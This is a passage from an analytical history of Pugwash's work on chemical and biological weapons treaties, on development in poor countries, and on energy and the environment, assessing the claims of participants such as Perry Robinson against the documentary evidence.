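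SIPRI reported that it approached 22 establishments in nine European countries and that 14 agreed to take part. They included a university institute in Copenhagen, pharmaceutical companies in England, France and Sweden, and laboratories in Prague, Bratislava and Warsaw. One factory refused because its country's laws did not allow such a visit. SIPRI admitted that it had chosen "rather easy cases", mostly places where it already knew people.

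A typical team consisted of two inspectors and a secretary, who stayed for a day or two. They filled in a questionnaire with the director, walked round the buildings and talked to staff. The inspectors needed visas, so the laboratories knew weeks or months ahead who was coming and when. The whole trial cost SIPRI about $11,000, but one large Western company spent nearly as much preparing for and hosting a single visit.

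The inspectors found that they did not have to see everything, because someone who knew how microbes are grown could learn a lot from a few important details. This made it easier to protect trade secrets. No establishment that took part refused to show them anything they considered relevant.

They also sketched a permanent system in which an international office would rate each laboratory by risk and throw a die twice a year to decide whether to visit it. The riskiest laboratories would get a visit about every seven months on average, and the least risky about every three years. Between visits, sealed instruments, which did not yet exist, would record the heat given off by fermentation, which might reveal a switch from one organism to another.

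SIPRI never tested whether its inspectors could detect cheating. Such a test would have required one team to equip a laboratory for secret production and another to inspect it, at a cost of about $100,000. Instead, SIPRI asked 77 scientists with some connection to the project how likely inspectors would be to discover the secret production of at least ten kilogrammes of microbes, or a comparable amount of a toxin or virus. The 51 who gave a figure put the chance at about one in two on average. Those who had not taken part in the inspections gave lower figures than those who had.

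The poll recorded the opinions of people with an interest in the answer. Its question also assumed unannounced visits, full production records and five earlier inspections by the same team, while SIPRI had announced its visits and had no such records. But a military stockpile would require far more than ten kilogrammes, and a larger programme should be easier to find. SIPRI concluded only that the trial counted against the view that verification was technically impossible whatever the political circumstances.

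The trial gave much better evidence that laboratories and companies in both Eastern and Western Europe would let foreign scientists in. But the governments negotiating the biological treaty made little use of this evidence. By early 1971 they were deciding against any serious verification, and the convention has almost none.

### Should biological weapons be banned first?

In October 1965 the study group decided to leave chemical weapons aside. Its members thought these weapons were already too well established for governments to agree on limits quickly. Biological weapons were less developed, so there might be time to stop them before armies came to depend on them.

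Six months earlier, a working group at the Venice conference that included several members of the study group had argued against treating biological weapons separately. It saw chemical and biological weapons as a continuous range, from agents that disable people temporarily to agents that kill. It feared that if countries got used to using one kind, they might start to use the others, so separate treatment could weaken the restraint on all of them.

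American forces' use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam made chemical weapons harder to ignore. In September 1967, the annual conference at Ronneby, Sweden, urged the study group to include chemical warfare in its work. Earlier conferences had asked for this without success, but this time the group agreed. SIPRI widened its own project too. It took over a symposium on chemical warfare that Pugwash had planned, and hired Perry Robinson, then a trainee patent lawyer, to organise it.

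The disagreement became important when Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in Geneva. SIPRI publicly opposed separating biological from chemical weapons. It feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would seem to condone chemical warfare while the United States was using chemicals in Vietnam. Many people saw this position as anti-Western.

The British had a practical reason for treating biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Fred Mulley told the cabinet on 12 July 1968 that progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol, according to the diary of his fellow minister Barbara Castle. Perry Robinson adds that the British hoped a biological treaty would make it harder for the Americans to stay outside the protocol, which they eventually joined.

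He believes Pugwash can claim some credit for this result, including through SIPRI. That is difficult to reconcile with SIPRI's public opposition to the split. He explains this by saying that British ministers in contact with SIPRI had earlier been encouraged to support the plan and had heard about the trial inspections, but he does not name anyone who encouraged them. Castle's diary records why Mulley wanted a separate treaty but not where Mulley got the idea, so SIPRI's influence on the British plan remains an assertion.

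The split produced a treaty much sooner. Both conventions grew out of talks that began in 1968, but governments concluded the biological one in four years and took about 25 to complete the chemical one. If they had insisted on doing both together, there might have been no biological treaty until the 1990s. The opponents of the split still got part of what they wanted. The 1972 convention covers toxins, which fall between chemical and biological weapons, and its members had to promise to negotiate on chemical weapons in good faith.

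### Meselson, Kissinger and Nixon

Perry Robinson's most ambitious claim is that Meselson introduced Henry Kissinger to serious thinking about controlling biological weapons at a Pugwash meeting, and that Kissinger later became the main influence on President Nixon's decision to give them up. In May 1967 the biological weapons group and the European security group both met at Mariánské Lázně in Czechoslovakia. Kissinger was then a professor at Harvard, where Meselson also taught, and had come for the meeting on European security. Two years later he was working for Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxins in 1970. The biological treaty followed.

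Nixon's renunciation and the date of the study group's meeting in Czechoslovakia are well documented. Meselson plausibly spoke to Kissinger at the meeting, since he commented on Perry Robinson's draft and would have known if the story was wrong. But Perry Robinson cites no document for the conversation, and he acknowledges that Kissinger heard about the subject elsewhere before the decision. Meselson and Kissinger were also colleagues at the same university and could have discussed it there.

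SIPRI's account of the American decision gives other reasons. Barnaby described growing public concern about CBW, congressional hearings and a policy review that Nixon had ordered. Meselson may still have contributed, as he may have influenced Kissinger by several routes. But the claim that the Pugwash meeting changed American policy is made without evidence.

The story supports one argument for a broad agenda. If the conversation took place as Perry Robinson describes, Pugwash brought a biologist and a strategist to the same town because it was working on both their subjects. A network that worked only on nuclear weapons would probably have invited Kissinger but not Meselson's group.

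### Inside the chemical plants

By the mid-1970s most governments had lost interest in CBW arms control, although they had promised to negotiate a chemical treaty. In August 1973 a working group at the annual conference in Aulanko, Finland, proposed a new study group to help the negotiators. The Finnish Pugwash group, led by the radiochemist Jorma Miettinen, took up the idea, and the first workshop met in Helsinki in April 1974. Its participants recommended a series of small meetings that would continue until governments banned chemical weapons. For the first time, the steering committee included a Soviet scientist, the chemist Oleg Reutov.

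The group spent most of its time on verification. Insecticide factories use some of the same chemistry as nerve gas production, so a treaty would need a way to check civilian industry. One idea was to follow phosphorus, an ingredient of most nerve agents, from one factory to the next and see if any went missing. Another was to sample river or waste water outside a factory. In 1977 laboratories in six countries analysed the same two samples and got similar results. This encouraged the group, but members warned that such tests alone could not prove whether a factory was making nerve gas.

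In August 1977 the group held a workshop in Cologne and Leverkusen, in West Germany, and visited an insecticide plant. According to the Pugwash Newsletter (1978), the visitors drew some reassuring conclusions. The plant did not have the safety equipment needed for highly toxic weapons, which a trained inspector would notice. Converting it would be slow and expensive. Workers moved between plants so often that news of any unusual change would soon spread.

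The group recognised that these conclusions had limits. Stricter safety rules might eventually make ordinary plants look more like weapons plants. Binary weapons, which combine two less dangerous chemicals to form nerve gas, were a more serious problem because a modern plant that made many products might be able to produce the ingredients without special protection.

The most useful information came from company representatives, who were less worried about inspections than about giving production figures to an international organisation. The companies already reported many of these figures to their own governments, but in confidence. They were also used to medicines inspections and to inspections by the Western European Union, and had found that inspectors could check a plant without learning its commercial secrets. Their experience suggested that a treaty could include international inspections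 of private companies, which negotiators might have expected industry to resist.

One member, the East German toxicologist Karlheinz Lohs, doubted that Pugwash should be doing this kind of work at all. He argued that governments could always find the technical means to monitor a treaty if they had the political will to agree to one. Scientists might discuss verification methods for decades, he said, and each new method could make the two sides more suspicious. He thought Pugwash should leave chemical analysis to scientific congresses and put more effort into expressing scientists' political and moral opposition to the weapons.

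Lohs was right that a good inspection method could not produce a treaty, as the trial inspections of biological laboratories had already shown. His view was also not politically neutral, because East and West disagreed at the time about how much on-site inspection was necessary. But without the technical work the group would have had much less to offer once governments were ready to negotiate. It continued to visit plants, in the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Lohs himself served on the steering committee, and his institute in Leipzig later helped with the group's research.

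Serious negotiations among many countries began in 1984. Perry Robinson claims that the visits made the negotiations easier, because senior people in the chemical industry already understood what a treaty would require of them. He accepts that companies might have become involved anyway, though probably more slowly and with more friction. His claim is plausible, since the newsletter documents the early contacts with industry and the treaty does allow international inspectors into private plants. The negotiating governments later carried out trial inspections similar to the study group's, but Perry Robinson does not show that they got the idea from Pugwash.

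Perry Robinson is more specific about a study of thiodiglycol, which Iraq was buying to make mustard gas but which also has ordinary uses in textiles and other industries. The study group and SIPRI investigated how much of it the world normally produced and used, in order to compare proposals for monitoring it. SIPRI published the results in 1991, and Perry Robinson writes that they had "concrete influence", including on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. Comparing drafts of the treaty from before and after the study could test this claim, but he does not do so, and the influence is therefore plausible but not documented.

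Perry Robinson thinks Pugwash's greatest achievement with governments was to make a chemical weapons treaty respectable. He recalls that Western officials often laughed at the idea in the late 1960s but supported it 20 years later. Other events may also have changed their attitude. In the 1980s, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using mustard gas against Iran, and in January 1989 representatives of 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. Pugwash may have helped, but Perry Robinson offers no way to separate its contribution from the effect of the war.

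By 1992 government negotiators outnumbered the older members at the workshops. Perry Robinson finds it "hard to imagine" that such close contact had no influence. Some influence seems likely, but it could have gone in either direction. He reports that governments occasionally tried to use Pugwash for their own purposes, and that many members of the Japanese group disapproved of working so closely with officials.

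### What the group did when governments were inactive

Perry Robinson noticed that research dominated the study group's work whenever governments were doing little about CBW. This happened in the mid-1960s, for much of the 1970s and early 1980s, and again in the mid-1990s. Officials have less reason to attend a workshop when they have nothing to negotiate, but scientists can still investigate how an inspection would work or which chemicals a treaty should cover. When governments returned to the subject, the group had proposals ready and could use its workshops to discuss the points that negotiators were arguing about.

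Attendance followed the same pattern. The 14 meetings between 1974 and 1983 averaged 21 people, and the 11 between 1985 and 1992 averaged 42. Some meetings were very small, such as the workshop at Mühlhausen in East Germany in August 1976, which only ten people attended. A few weeks earlier, an accident at Seveso in Italy had released a cloud of poison. The Pugwash Newsletter (1976) reported that the participants cited the accident as a very small example of what chemical weapons might do.

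The group also kept meeting when official talks were going badly. The Pugwash Newsletter (1982) described American-Soviet negotiations on chemical weapons as at a standstill that spring, largely because of American allegations that the weapons had been used in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Thirty-one people from 19 countries still attended the March workshop in Geneva. The group did not always respond quickly to events, however. Its longest gap between meetings, from February 1983 to October 1985, included the start of serious negotiations.

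This is good evidence that a small group can survive a quiet period in its own subject. We can learn much less from it about whether new subjects kept Pugwash going when people lost interest in nuclear war, because the quiet periods for chemical weapons and nuclear war came at different times. In the 1970s, when governments neglected chemical weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating about missiles. The early 1980s were a bad time for chemical talks, but people had not forgotten about nuclear war.

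Perry Robinson attributes the group's success partly to Pugwash's broad aims and flexible structure. He argues that other organisations could arrange contacts with officials, keep those contacts going, do research or inform the public, but only Pugwash tried to do all four over a long period. Its flexibility certainly helped at the beginning, when the organisers at Karlovy Vary added a working group that was not on the agenda. But the study group kept going afterwards mostly because of its narrow focus. It had one subject and the same leading figure throughout, and from 1974 it had a treaty to work towards.

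### After the chemical treaty

Governments had agreed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention by late summer 1992, so the study group had reached the goal it set itself in 1974. In 1993 its members formed a new group to work on putting both conventions into practice, in close partnership with the Harvard Sussex Program, a research project on CBW run from two universities.

The new group held one series of workshops in the Netherlands, with officials from the organisation that enforces the chemical treaty. It held another in Geneva, where governments were negotiating a protocol to add the verification measures that the biological treaty lacked. Each workshop also spent a session on the other treaty, because members still believed that the bans on chemical and biological weapons depended on each other. *Geneva meeting on Strengthening the BWC* (Feakes, 1997) reports that 47 people from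 20 countries attended the September 1997 workshop, including some from China, India, Iran, Israel and Pakistan.

The group's tenth workshop, held in Geneva on 28 and 29 November 1998, dealt with unresolved issues in the protocol negotiations. Perry Robinson reported in his paper for the meeting that 120 states had joined the chemical convention. Pugwash was starting a programme to teach people in science and industry about both treaties, because he and his colleagues expected support to weaken once the treaties began to impose costs.

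## Development: a wide subject handled mostly by temporary working groups

Pugwash scientists who worked on developing countries had no treaty to aim for. Their subject had no clear limits and included food, water, population, schools, industry and the organisation of research. Temporary working groups at the annual conferences did most of the work. These groups produced many proposals, but nearly all of them required action by others, usually a United Nations agency or the governments of rich countries.

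### Udaipur: proposals for the United Nations

At the twelfth conference, in Udaipur in January 1964, one working group discussed science and technology in developing nations. Pugwash printed the group's report, with 16 recommendations, in its newsletter.

The group wanted each developed country to give about 1 per cent of its gross national product in aid every year, with 5 per cent of that aid reserved for science and technology. It wanted developing countries to raise their own spending on research, development and graduate education to between 2 and 3 per cent of national product. As evidence that this spending would pay off, it cited Japan, where agricultural research and education had returned at least 35 per cent a year for several decades. Japan was unusually successful, so its returns were a poor guide to what Ethiopia or Pakistan could expect. The group partly recognised this problem,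 and advised countries to increase spending only as fast as they could find competent people.

The group's most detailed proposal was for an Institute for Resources Analyses. The group believed no UN agency studied a region's problems as a whole, and it gave the example of the Ganges-Brahmaputra basin, where about 140 million people lived and farmers grew crops only during the summer monsoon. Irrigation would allow a second harvest and perhaps a third. But if the population kept growing, the countryside would become severely overcrowded, and the money for irrigation might do more good in industry and transport. Engineers, agronomists, economists and sociologists would have to work out together which investment was better.

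The institute would have a small, highly paid staff, who would identify such problems, find university teams to study them and train people from the countries concerned. The group asked UNESCO to take a leading part in setting it up and estimated that the institute itself would cost about $500,000 a year. The countries that supplied the teams, and any others that were interested, would pay for the studies, so the scheme depended on governments volunteering money to study rivers in other countries. Five years later, the development group at Sochi asked for a different institution and did not mention this one.

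The Udaipur group also supported a plan for a World Health Research Centre, which had already reached governments. Participants at the 1961 conference in Stowe, Vermont, had looked for large scientific projects that East and West could run together, and thought medicine especially suitable. WHO began a study in late 1962, with many Pugwash scientists as advisers. The resulting plan called for 1,200 to 1,300 scientists and a budget of about $30 million a year.

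WHO's member governments discussed the plan in March 1964. Norway, Sweden, France, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia and Pakistan supported major parts of it. The United States wanted to begin with one or two of its functions. Britain, some Commonwealth countries and the Soviet Union had reservations, particularly about laboratory research. Nearly all of them agreed on a better exchange of health information, and the governments asked for more details before deciding on the rest.

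Opinion did not divide along East-West lines, which supports the view that the two sides could cooperate on such subjects. But Britain and the Soviet Union also shared doubts. Once governments had to consider a large budget, they could agree on much less than the scientists had proposed.

### Addis Ababa: could Pugwash add anything?

The fifteenth conference met in Addis Ababa from 29 December 1965 to 3 January 1966, with the Haile Selassie I Foundation among its sponsors. It was the first to deal mainly with developing countries. Four of its five working groups discussed development, and the fifth discussed security.

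Pugwash admitted in its newsletter that it had been "a matter of conjecture" whether the conference could contribute much, because so many high-level technical conferences already dealt with aid. Africa Hall, where the participants met, hosted a larger international conference about every two weeks. UN agencies also had permanent staff who could spend years on a question, whereas a working group had less than a week.

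One group's estimates of food needs, which Pugwash published in April 1966, show how ambitious the participants were despite this. The group calculated that developing countries had been short of 27 million tons of grain, or its equivalent in other food, in 1964–65. It estimated that the shortage would be about 50 million tons by 1980, or 150 million if people were to eat 10 per cent better, which the group thought essential.

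To feed themselves at the higher level, these countries would have to produce about 300 million tons more than the 650 million they produced in 1965. The group put the necessary investment at $80 billion over 15 years. Meeting the shortage without enough new production would cost about $110 billion over the same period. Investment looked cheaper, and it would also leave farms able to grow an extra $31 billion worth of food every year.

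The group did not show how it had calculated these totals. It also said that the investment would succeed only with fundamental social changes, such as giving land to the people who farmed it, but did not estimate what those would cost. Its technical advice was more useful. Fertiliser could do harm without enough water, and heavier crops attracted more pests, so a country that paid for only one improvement might gain little. But agricultural agencies already employed experts on such questions, and it is hard to see what a private meeting of scientists added.

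The other groups focused more on how scientists should work with governments. They recommended that each developing country create a scientific advisory body that answered to the whole cabinet rather than a single minister. They wanted universities in rich and poor countries to form lasting partnerships, and Eastern and Western institutes to help the same institute in a developing country. They also thought senior scientists should sometimes leave research for a time to work in government.

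These proposals drew on what participants knew from their own careers. The discussions were also easy, with little sign of East-West conflict, whereas the security group at the same conference could not agree on a statement about Vietnam.

The newsletter's writer noticed that participants from developing countries had little interest in disputes between the two blocs, which they saw as "the luxury of the big powers". This complicates the case for East-West cooperation. Many of the older participants valued work on development partly as a way to improve relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, but scientists from Africa and Asia wanted results in their own countries.

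### Ronneby and the American subcommittee

Development had a smaller place at the next conferences. The 1966 meeting at Sopot, Poland, concentrated on disarmament and security. About 200 people attended the tenth-anniversary conference at Ronneby, Sweden, in September 1967. Development shared one of its six working groups with education and technology, and one of its three symposia with international cooperation. Ivan Málek, the Czechoslovak microbiologist who had helped to start the work on biological weapons, gave one of the three main papers there.

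*Annual Report* (Feld, 1967) states that participants at Ronneby enthusiastically accepted a proposal for more small conferences on limited topics, with better preparation and results worth publishing. National groups would take responsibility for continuing studies. The Czechoslovak group, for example, offered to hold an annual meeting on European security.

The nearest equivalent for development was a US subcommittee. American participants had become more interested in the subject, so the American Academy of Arts and Sciences appointed a Subcommittee on Development, chaired by Eugene Rabinowitch. Six of its 11 members also sat on the main US Pugwash committee, including Roger Revelle. The others included the economist Theodore Schultz.

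The subcommittee let people work on development between conferences. But it belonged to one rich country, and it could not decide what an international conference would discuss or whom Pugwash would invite. The steering committee for chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, chose the subjects and participants for its own workshops.

### "Not very effective"

At Sochi in October 1969, the development group described Pugwash's earlier work on development as "not very effective" because it lacked continuity and adequate preparation. The group's full report survives alongside Feld's memoranda. Its members wanted Pugwash to do more on the subject, so they had no reason to exaggerate its failures. They did not say which proposals had failed or how they judged this, but one of their own recommendations supports the complaint. They called for a foundation to support research in developing countries,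 as two previous conferences had already done.

The group suggested that it draft the next conference's development agenda itself. A core of members would stay in touch during the year, follow up the proposals and report on what had happened to them. Varsavsky, Engelhardt, Ashok Parthasarathi of India and a member named Hansen would prepare the details with the American subcommittee. The group called this "a very informal committee".

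Better preparation would have helped, but the subject would still have been broad. In a few days, the Sochi group discussed nutrition, population and water and designed a foundation, each of which needed different experts. The chemical weapons group, by contrast, could spend several workshops on how to inspect a factory because its members had agreed on the treaty's purpose.

The Sochi group proposed one standing study group, to compare the water available in dry regions with what people would need by the end of the century. This was a more manageable task than "development", and Pugwash could bring engineers, economists and sociologists together for it. But the Sochi group's argument about frank discussion held only if agencies were keeping their experts from saying something, and the group gave no example of this.

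National groups were meanwhile planning symposia on narrower topics. The West German group had arranged one on protein for May 1970, and the French group intended to hold one in West Africa on training people to run water projects. These meetings could examine a subject in more depth than a conference could, but each depended on a different host, and no permanent group connected them.

### A foundation for scientists in poor countries

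The Sochi group's most complete proposal was for an International Foundation for Scientific and Technical Development. It would pay scientists and engineers to do research in their own universities and laboratories at home. The group expected that fewer young scientists would then emigrate, that their countries could use their abilities, and that students would learn from teachers active in research. Before the conference, the physicist Robert Marshak had been a possible author of an American paper on the idea.

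Suppose a chemist at an African university wanted to study a local crop. Her university would first have to approve the proposal, and a committee of scientists from developed and developing countries would then judge its quality and her competence. If the committee approved, the foundation would normally pay the university for three years and promise to renew the grant if a review after two years was favourable. Grants would average $8,000 a year, or $24,000 over three years, with a maximum of $50,000.

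The money could pay for equipment, books and technicians, including glass blowers and instrument makers. It could also cover up to half of a scientist's salary so that she could teach less. If she needed a costly instrument such as a mass spectrometer, the foundation would arrange for another institution to let her use one. Groups of three or four scientists could apply together, because a single researcher might be too isolated to do good work.

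The foundation would choose fields that were useful to developing countries and did not need expensive equipment. The group's long list included nutrition, plant genetics, metallurgy, geology and demography. In applied science, the foundation would give priority to problems that laboratories in rich countries had little reason to study, such as tropical insects.

The members suggested a budget of $2 million a year for the first three years, with no more than $250,000 of it for administration. The remaining $1.75 million would fund about 220 average grants at any one time, or four or five per country if spread evenly over 50 countries. The group intended the programme to be small because it wanted to begin with one or a few fields as an experiment.

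Judging proposals mainly on scientific quality would probably have made it impossible to spread grants evenly among countries. Those that already had good universities, such as India, would have submitted more of the strongest proposals. The group tried to reduce the disadvantage for scientists elsewhere by paying for technicians and basic equipment, but only those who won a grant could get this help.

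A larger weakness was that nobody had promised the money. The group named governments, international agencies, charitable foundations and companies as possible donors, including oil, mining, chemical and computer firms. It wanted a governing board with wide experience and thought the members of a UN advisory committee on science and development might serve. It did not say who would approach the donors or the possible board members.

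The Continuing Committee was more cautious. The working group had recommended creating the foundation, but the committee's public statement called the idea "worthy of study". In the shortened report attached to the statement, the committee replaced the amounts for individual grants with a remark that grants should be relatively small. The working group put the foundation first on its list of suggested topics for the 1970 conference.

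The International Foundation for Science, which began work in Stockholm in 1972, also gives small research grants to scientists in developing countries. It closely resembles the Pugwash plan, and the repeated Pugwash discussions plausibly contributed to its creation. But the Sochi papers are three years older, so they cannot show that its founders used the plan. A founding document that cited the plan, or a donor who recalled first hearing of the idea at a Pugwash meeting, would be much stronger evidence.

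### What research alone could not do

The Stanford symposium on research priorities for developing countries took place around the beginning of September 1970. Its housing list includes Parthasarathi and Varsavsky, two of the four people whom the Sochi group had asked a year earlier to prepare the symposium. It also includes Rabinowitch, Revelle and Schultz from the American subcommittee, as well as the Pakistani physicist Abdus Salam and the Kenyan entomologist Thomas Odhiambo.

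In a 1970 letter from the California Institute of Technology, the anthropologist Thayer Scudder questioned whether they were concentrating on the right problem. He had declined an invitation to Stanford because he expected to be in Africa. Since 1956 he and a colleague had been studying the Gwembe Tonga in Zambia, 55,000 of whom had been displaced by the Kariba dam. He had also advised the World Bank and UN agencies on rural development.

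Scudder argued that centres of excellence for research were usually not enough. A technical solution had little value unless the people it was meant for understood and chose to use it, and in his experience they often did not. He thought the weakest link was frequently the extension service, the government staff who advise farmers. In his view, scientists needed to work with these officials and with rural people, and research centres should employ economists, sociologists and anthropologists as well as natural scientists.

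Scudder made an exception for research on a single, well-defined improvement, such as a new variety of wheat. But new cereals might need fertiliser and irrigation that only richer farmers could afford, so they could increase inequality or drive labourers into the cities. If large areas depended on one delicate variety, a pest might sharply reduce the harvest several years later. He wanted someone to study these risks before the new crops spread further.

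His criticism also applied to the proposed foundation. The Sochi group had recognised that new farming methods needed markets and local research, but most of the foundation's money would still have gone to academic scientists, and a grant could keep a good chemist at her university without changing anything on a farm. Scudder suspected that Pugwash would consider extension services outside its remit. If he was right about their importance, much of the work that mattered most was local administration, where an international network of scientists had little to offer.

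### From food and water to arms and technology

Population, one of the Sochi group's three main problems in 1969, came up again at Sinaia in 1971. Carl Djerassi, who had written the Sochi paper on contraceptives, also led the discussion at Sinaia, but the recommendations were different. The Sochi group had wanted national regulators to hand over the approval of clinical trials to WHO, because a new contraceptive took at least ten years to develop.

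Two years later the Continuing Committee called for free contraception and legal abortion, and suggested looking into a centre in the Congo where scientists could breed apes for research. *Pugwash on the Population Problem* (Hannes Alfvén, 1971) reports that the committee also planned a working group on population for the following year. Djerassi's presence gave the subject some continuity, but the committee did not report in its statement what had happened to the WHO proposal.

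By the 1976 conference at Mühlhausen, in East Germany, the organisers had changed the questions for discussion. The agenda that Pugwash circulated had four headings, the last of which was "Development and security". It covered the arms race in conventional weapons, the use of oil money to buy arms, and the possibility that countries might use food or oil to put pressure on poorer ones. It also listed the activities of multinational companies as a possible threat to the security of developing countries. Participants were also to consider a code of behaviour for international scientific cooperation.

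This agenda suited Pugwash better than crop yields did, because many participants understood the arms trade, and agricultural and health agencies had no special knowledge of how weapons and development were related. But it also meant that earlier questions about food, water and research grants had disappeared from the main agenda, whether or not anyone had answered them.

Some participants kept coming for a decade but had no single task to return to, so the lack of continuity was not simply a matter of losing people. Parthasarathi and Engelhardt, whom the Sochi group had named in 1969, were both on the Mühlhausen list. Victor Rabinowitch had been a member of the American subcommittee in 1967, was on the housing list for Stanford and attended the workshop on disarmament and development at Baden in 1979.

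In a 1977 statement of principles, Pugwash credited scientists from developing countries with an important part in producing a code of conduct on technology transfer. The statement gives no details to check this against. Pugwash also said that disarmament and international security remained its main concern, and that it gave high priority to the links between peace, disarmament and development.

### The guidelines of 1979

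The United Nations planned a conference on science and technology for development in Vienna in August 1979. This gave Pugwash an official negotiation with a set date, which it had usually lacked in this field. Pugwash prepared two documents, a set of guidelines for international scientific cooperation and a statement on military technology.

The leaders of Pugwash still disagreed about how much weight to give the economic development of poor countries relative to arms control. The Executive Committee discussed the question in December 1978 but, according to the Pugwash newsletter, could not reach unanimity and agreed to return to it in March. The committee also discussed complaints about the quality of conference papers. Martin Kaplan, who now edited the newsletter, attributed part of the problem to the wide range of topics and wanted fewer "long-winded platitudes".

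The same issue contained the final text of the guidelines. Twenty-four scientists from 15 countries drafted the statement on military technology at the Baden workshop in March 1979, and Pugwash printed it in May. According to the statement, world military spending was about $400 billion a year, and more than 400,000 scientists and engineers, a quarter of the world's scientific and technical workforce, worked on weapons.

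The scientists at Baden argued that this slowed economic growth. They noted that among the developed market economies, West Germany and Japan spent the least on defence and had done best, and that Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland seemed to show the same pattern among the communist countries. Five countries are weak evidence, since each might have grown quickly for other reasons. The argument that engineers cannot design missiles and irrigation pumps at the same time is more convincing, but it does not show that governments would move them to pumps if they stopped building missiles.

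To make that connection, the statement proposed that all countries pay a tax on their military spending into a central fund for development. Governments had refused earlier proposals to cut their forces and give away some of the savings. The tax would let them keep their forces but make those forces more expensive. Payments would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. The Vienna conference agreed to set up a fund for science and technology in developing countries, but the fund relied on voluntary contributions, not a tax on military spending.

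Kaplan made a much stronger claim for the guidelines in his May editorial. Some readers had told him that Pugwash statements disappeared in the paperwork at UN conferences. He replied that many of the recommendations were now in the draft programme of the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc. He thought a good number would probably survive the remaining talks, because several UN agencies and some developed countries had also recognised their value.

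Kaplan's claim about the draft is plausible, because he was writing just after the conference's preparatory committee had met, and Pugwash had finished its guidelines in time for the negotiators to use them. But he did not name any recommendation that the Group of 77 had adopted. Developing countries were already pressing for better access to technology, so similar wording could have come from their own officials or from other organisations.

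His editorial also cannot show what happened in Vienna, because it appeared three months before the conference. To show that Pugwash influenced the result, one would have to trace a recommendation that first appeared in the guidelines through the Group of 77's draft and into the programme that governments adopted. Without that, the guidelines are good evidence that Pugwash could prepare a timely proposal for an upcoming negotiation, but much weaker evidence that governments acted on it.

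## Energy and the environment, and the later return to weapons

Pugwash came to environmental subjects through energy, which many of its physicists already understood. The 1957 agenda had included the hazards of nuclear energy in peacetime. In April 1968, 40 people from 16 countries met in London to discuss how to control civilian nuclear power so that it would not help more countries build the bomb. A year later, 32 people from 14 countries attended a London symposium on the economics of energy production, particularly nuclear power. The organisers had first planned a broader meeting, but Feld told his colleagues that they had tried to limit its scope after criticism from the US Pugwash committee and others.

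Pugwash also planned a meeting on human ecology in Prague for 1970, but probably never held it. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who gave the presidential address at Sinaia in 1971, listed the 14 Pugwash symposia that took place between April 1968 and April 1971. The Prague meeting is not on his list, and none of the 14 titles mentions pollution or the environment. Prague did host a symposium on environmental problems in May 1971, but it was a meeting of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

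The environment therefore entered the Pugwash agenda mainly through the annual conferences. At Sinaia, a separate working group discussed the international side of environmental problems. Its members thought population growth was only one cause of the damage to the biosphere. They expected the damage to become more threatening if the population of the rich countries, which polluted more, kept growing.

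### Why should Pugwash discuss population?

Alfvén made the fullest case for the new subjects in a working paper on population for the Sinaia conference. An early proposal to give population a high priority had met objections within Pugwash, and he answered seven of them.

Alfvén began by calculating how fast a population grows. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a constant yearly rate a, its size after T years is N = N₀e^(aT). The world rate was then 0.023, or 2.3 per cent, which would increase the population tenfold in about 100 years. A tenfold increase over 1,000 years would need an average rate of only 0.0023. (His paper gives 0.0007, which would merely double the population.) Rapid growth therefore had to end fairly soon, and people could influence only how it ended and at what population.

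Alfvén was right that such population growth could not last, but this did not show that a catastrophe was close. He saw no basis for the view that growth would slow by itself as people became richer. The world rate has since fallen below 1 per cent a year without the disaster he feared, though birth control programmes as well as rising incomes may have contributed.

Two of the objections concerned Pugwash itself. One was that other organisations already worked on population. Alfvén replied that the same could be said of anything Pugwash did, since the United Nations also dealt with the arms race. But in a lecture two months earlier he had said that Pugwash was useful in arms control because scientists could talk in private as colleagues, whereas official negotiators risked their careers if they gave too much away. That advantage matters most when hostile governments are bargaining with each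 other, and much less when a health ministry is deciding how to distribute contraceptives.

The other objection was that population growth does not make the world politically unstable, and so is not a matter for Pugwash. Alfvén accepted that this might be true, because hungry and uneducated people were usually too passive to start a revolution. But he answered that Pugwash had to seek "a minimum of food and happiness" for everyone, as well as stability. His answer was more candid than the Sochi development group's claim that poverty threatened peace as much as the arms race did. It also removed any clear limit on the agenda, since nearly every serious problem affects people's food or happiness.

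### Energy and environment at Munich

By 1977 energy and the environment had spread across most of the annual conference. Six of the eight working groups Pugwash planned for Munich that August had at least one of these subjects on their agenda.

| Working group | Items on energy or the environment |
|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Diversion of nuclear materials to weapons |
| Other arms control | Environmental warfare, as an example of a new weapon |
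| Security of developing nations | Effects of progress in peaceful nuclear energy |
| Development of poor nations | Energy needs for development |
| Energy, resources and population | Alternatives to oil and fission, minerals, the wealth of the seas, food supplies, possible limits on consumption |
| Environmental hazards | Pollutants, nuclear and other wastes, international monitoring and standards |

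Nuclear power came up in four of these groups. The arms controllers were to discuss whether its materials might be used in bombs, while others considered its effect on developing countries, its alternatives and its waste. A government deciding whether to build reactors would need to weigh all of these together. Pugwash had people who could have done so, but its organisers had put them in separate groups.

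One item on the environmental hazards group's agenda, monitoring pollution across borders, suited Pugwash well. Such monitoring requires governments to agree on what to measure, who may measure it and how far to trust the results, and Pugwash scientists had spent years on the same questions about weapons. The resources group, by contrast, was to consider whether anyone could define a maximum level of consumption. That is mostly a political and ethical question, which scientists were unlikely to settle in a few days of private discussion.

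In a paper on its own methods for the same conference, Pugwash advised its organisers to take up a topic "only if we have something to say on it", and not because they felt they ought to say something. It also told the Council to refuse any symposium whose topic was diffuse or which could not attract enough experts. It gave chemical warfare as its example of a subject that deserved a continuing series of workshops, and named no environmental equivalent.

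### Where the environment met weapons

Nuclear power was the strongest link between Pugwash's old subject and its new ones, because the same materials and skills can serve a power station or a weapons programme. The 1968 symposium dealt with this overlap. A Pugwash monograph on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, edited by Frank Barnaby, was on sale by May 1969 and probably came out of that meeting. Most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's text was already settled when the symposium met, three months before the treaty opened for signature, so the meeting was better placed to influence how inspectors would apply the treaty than what it said.

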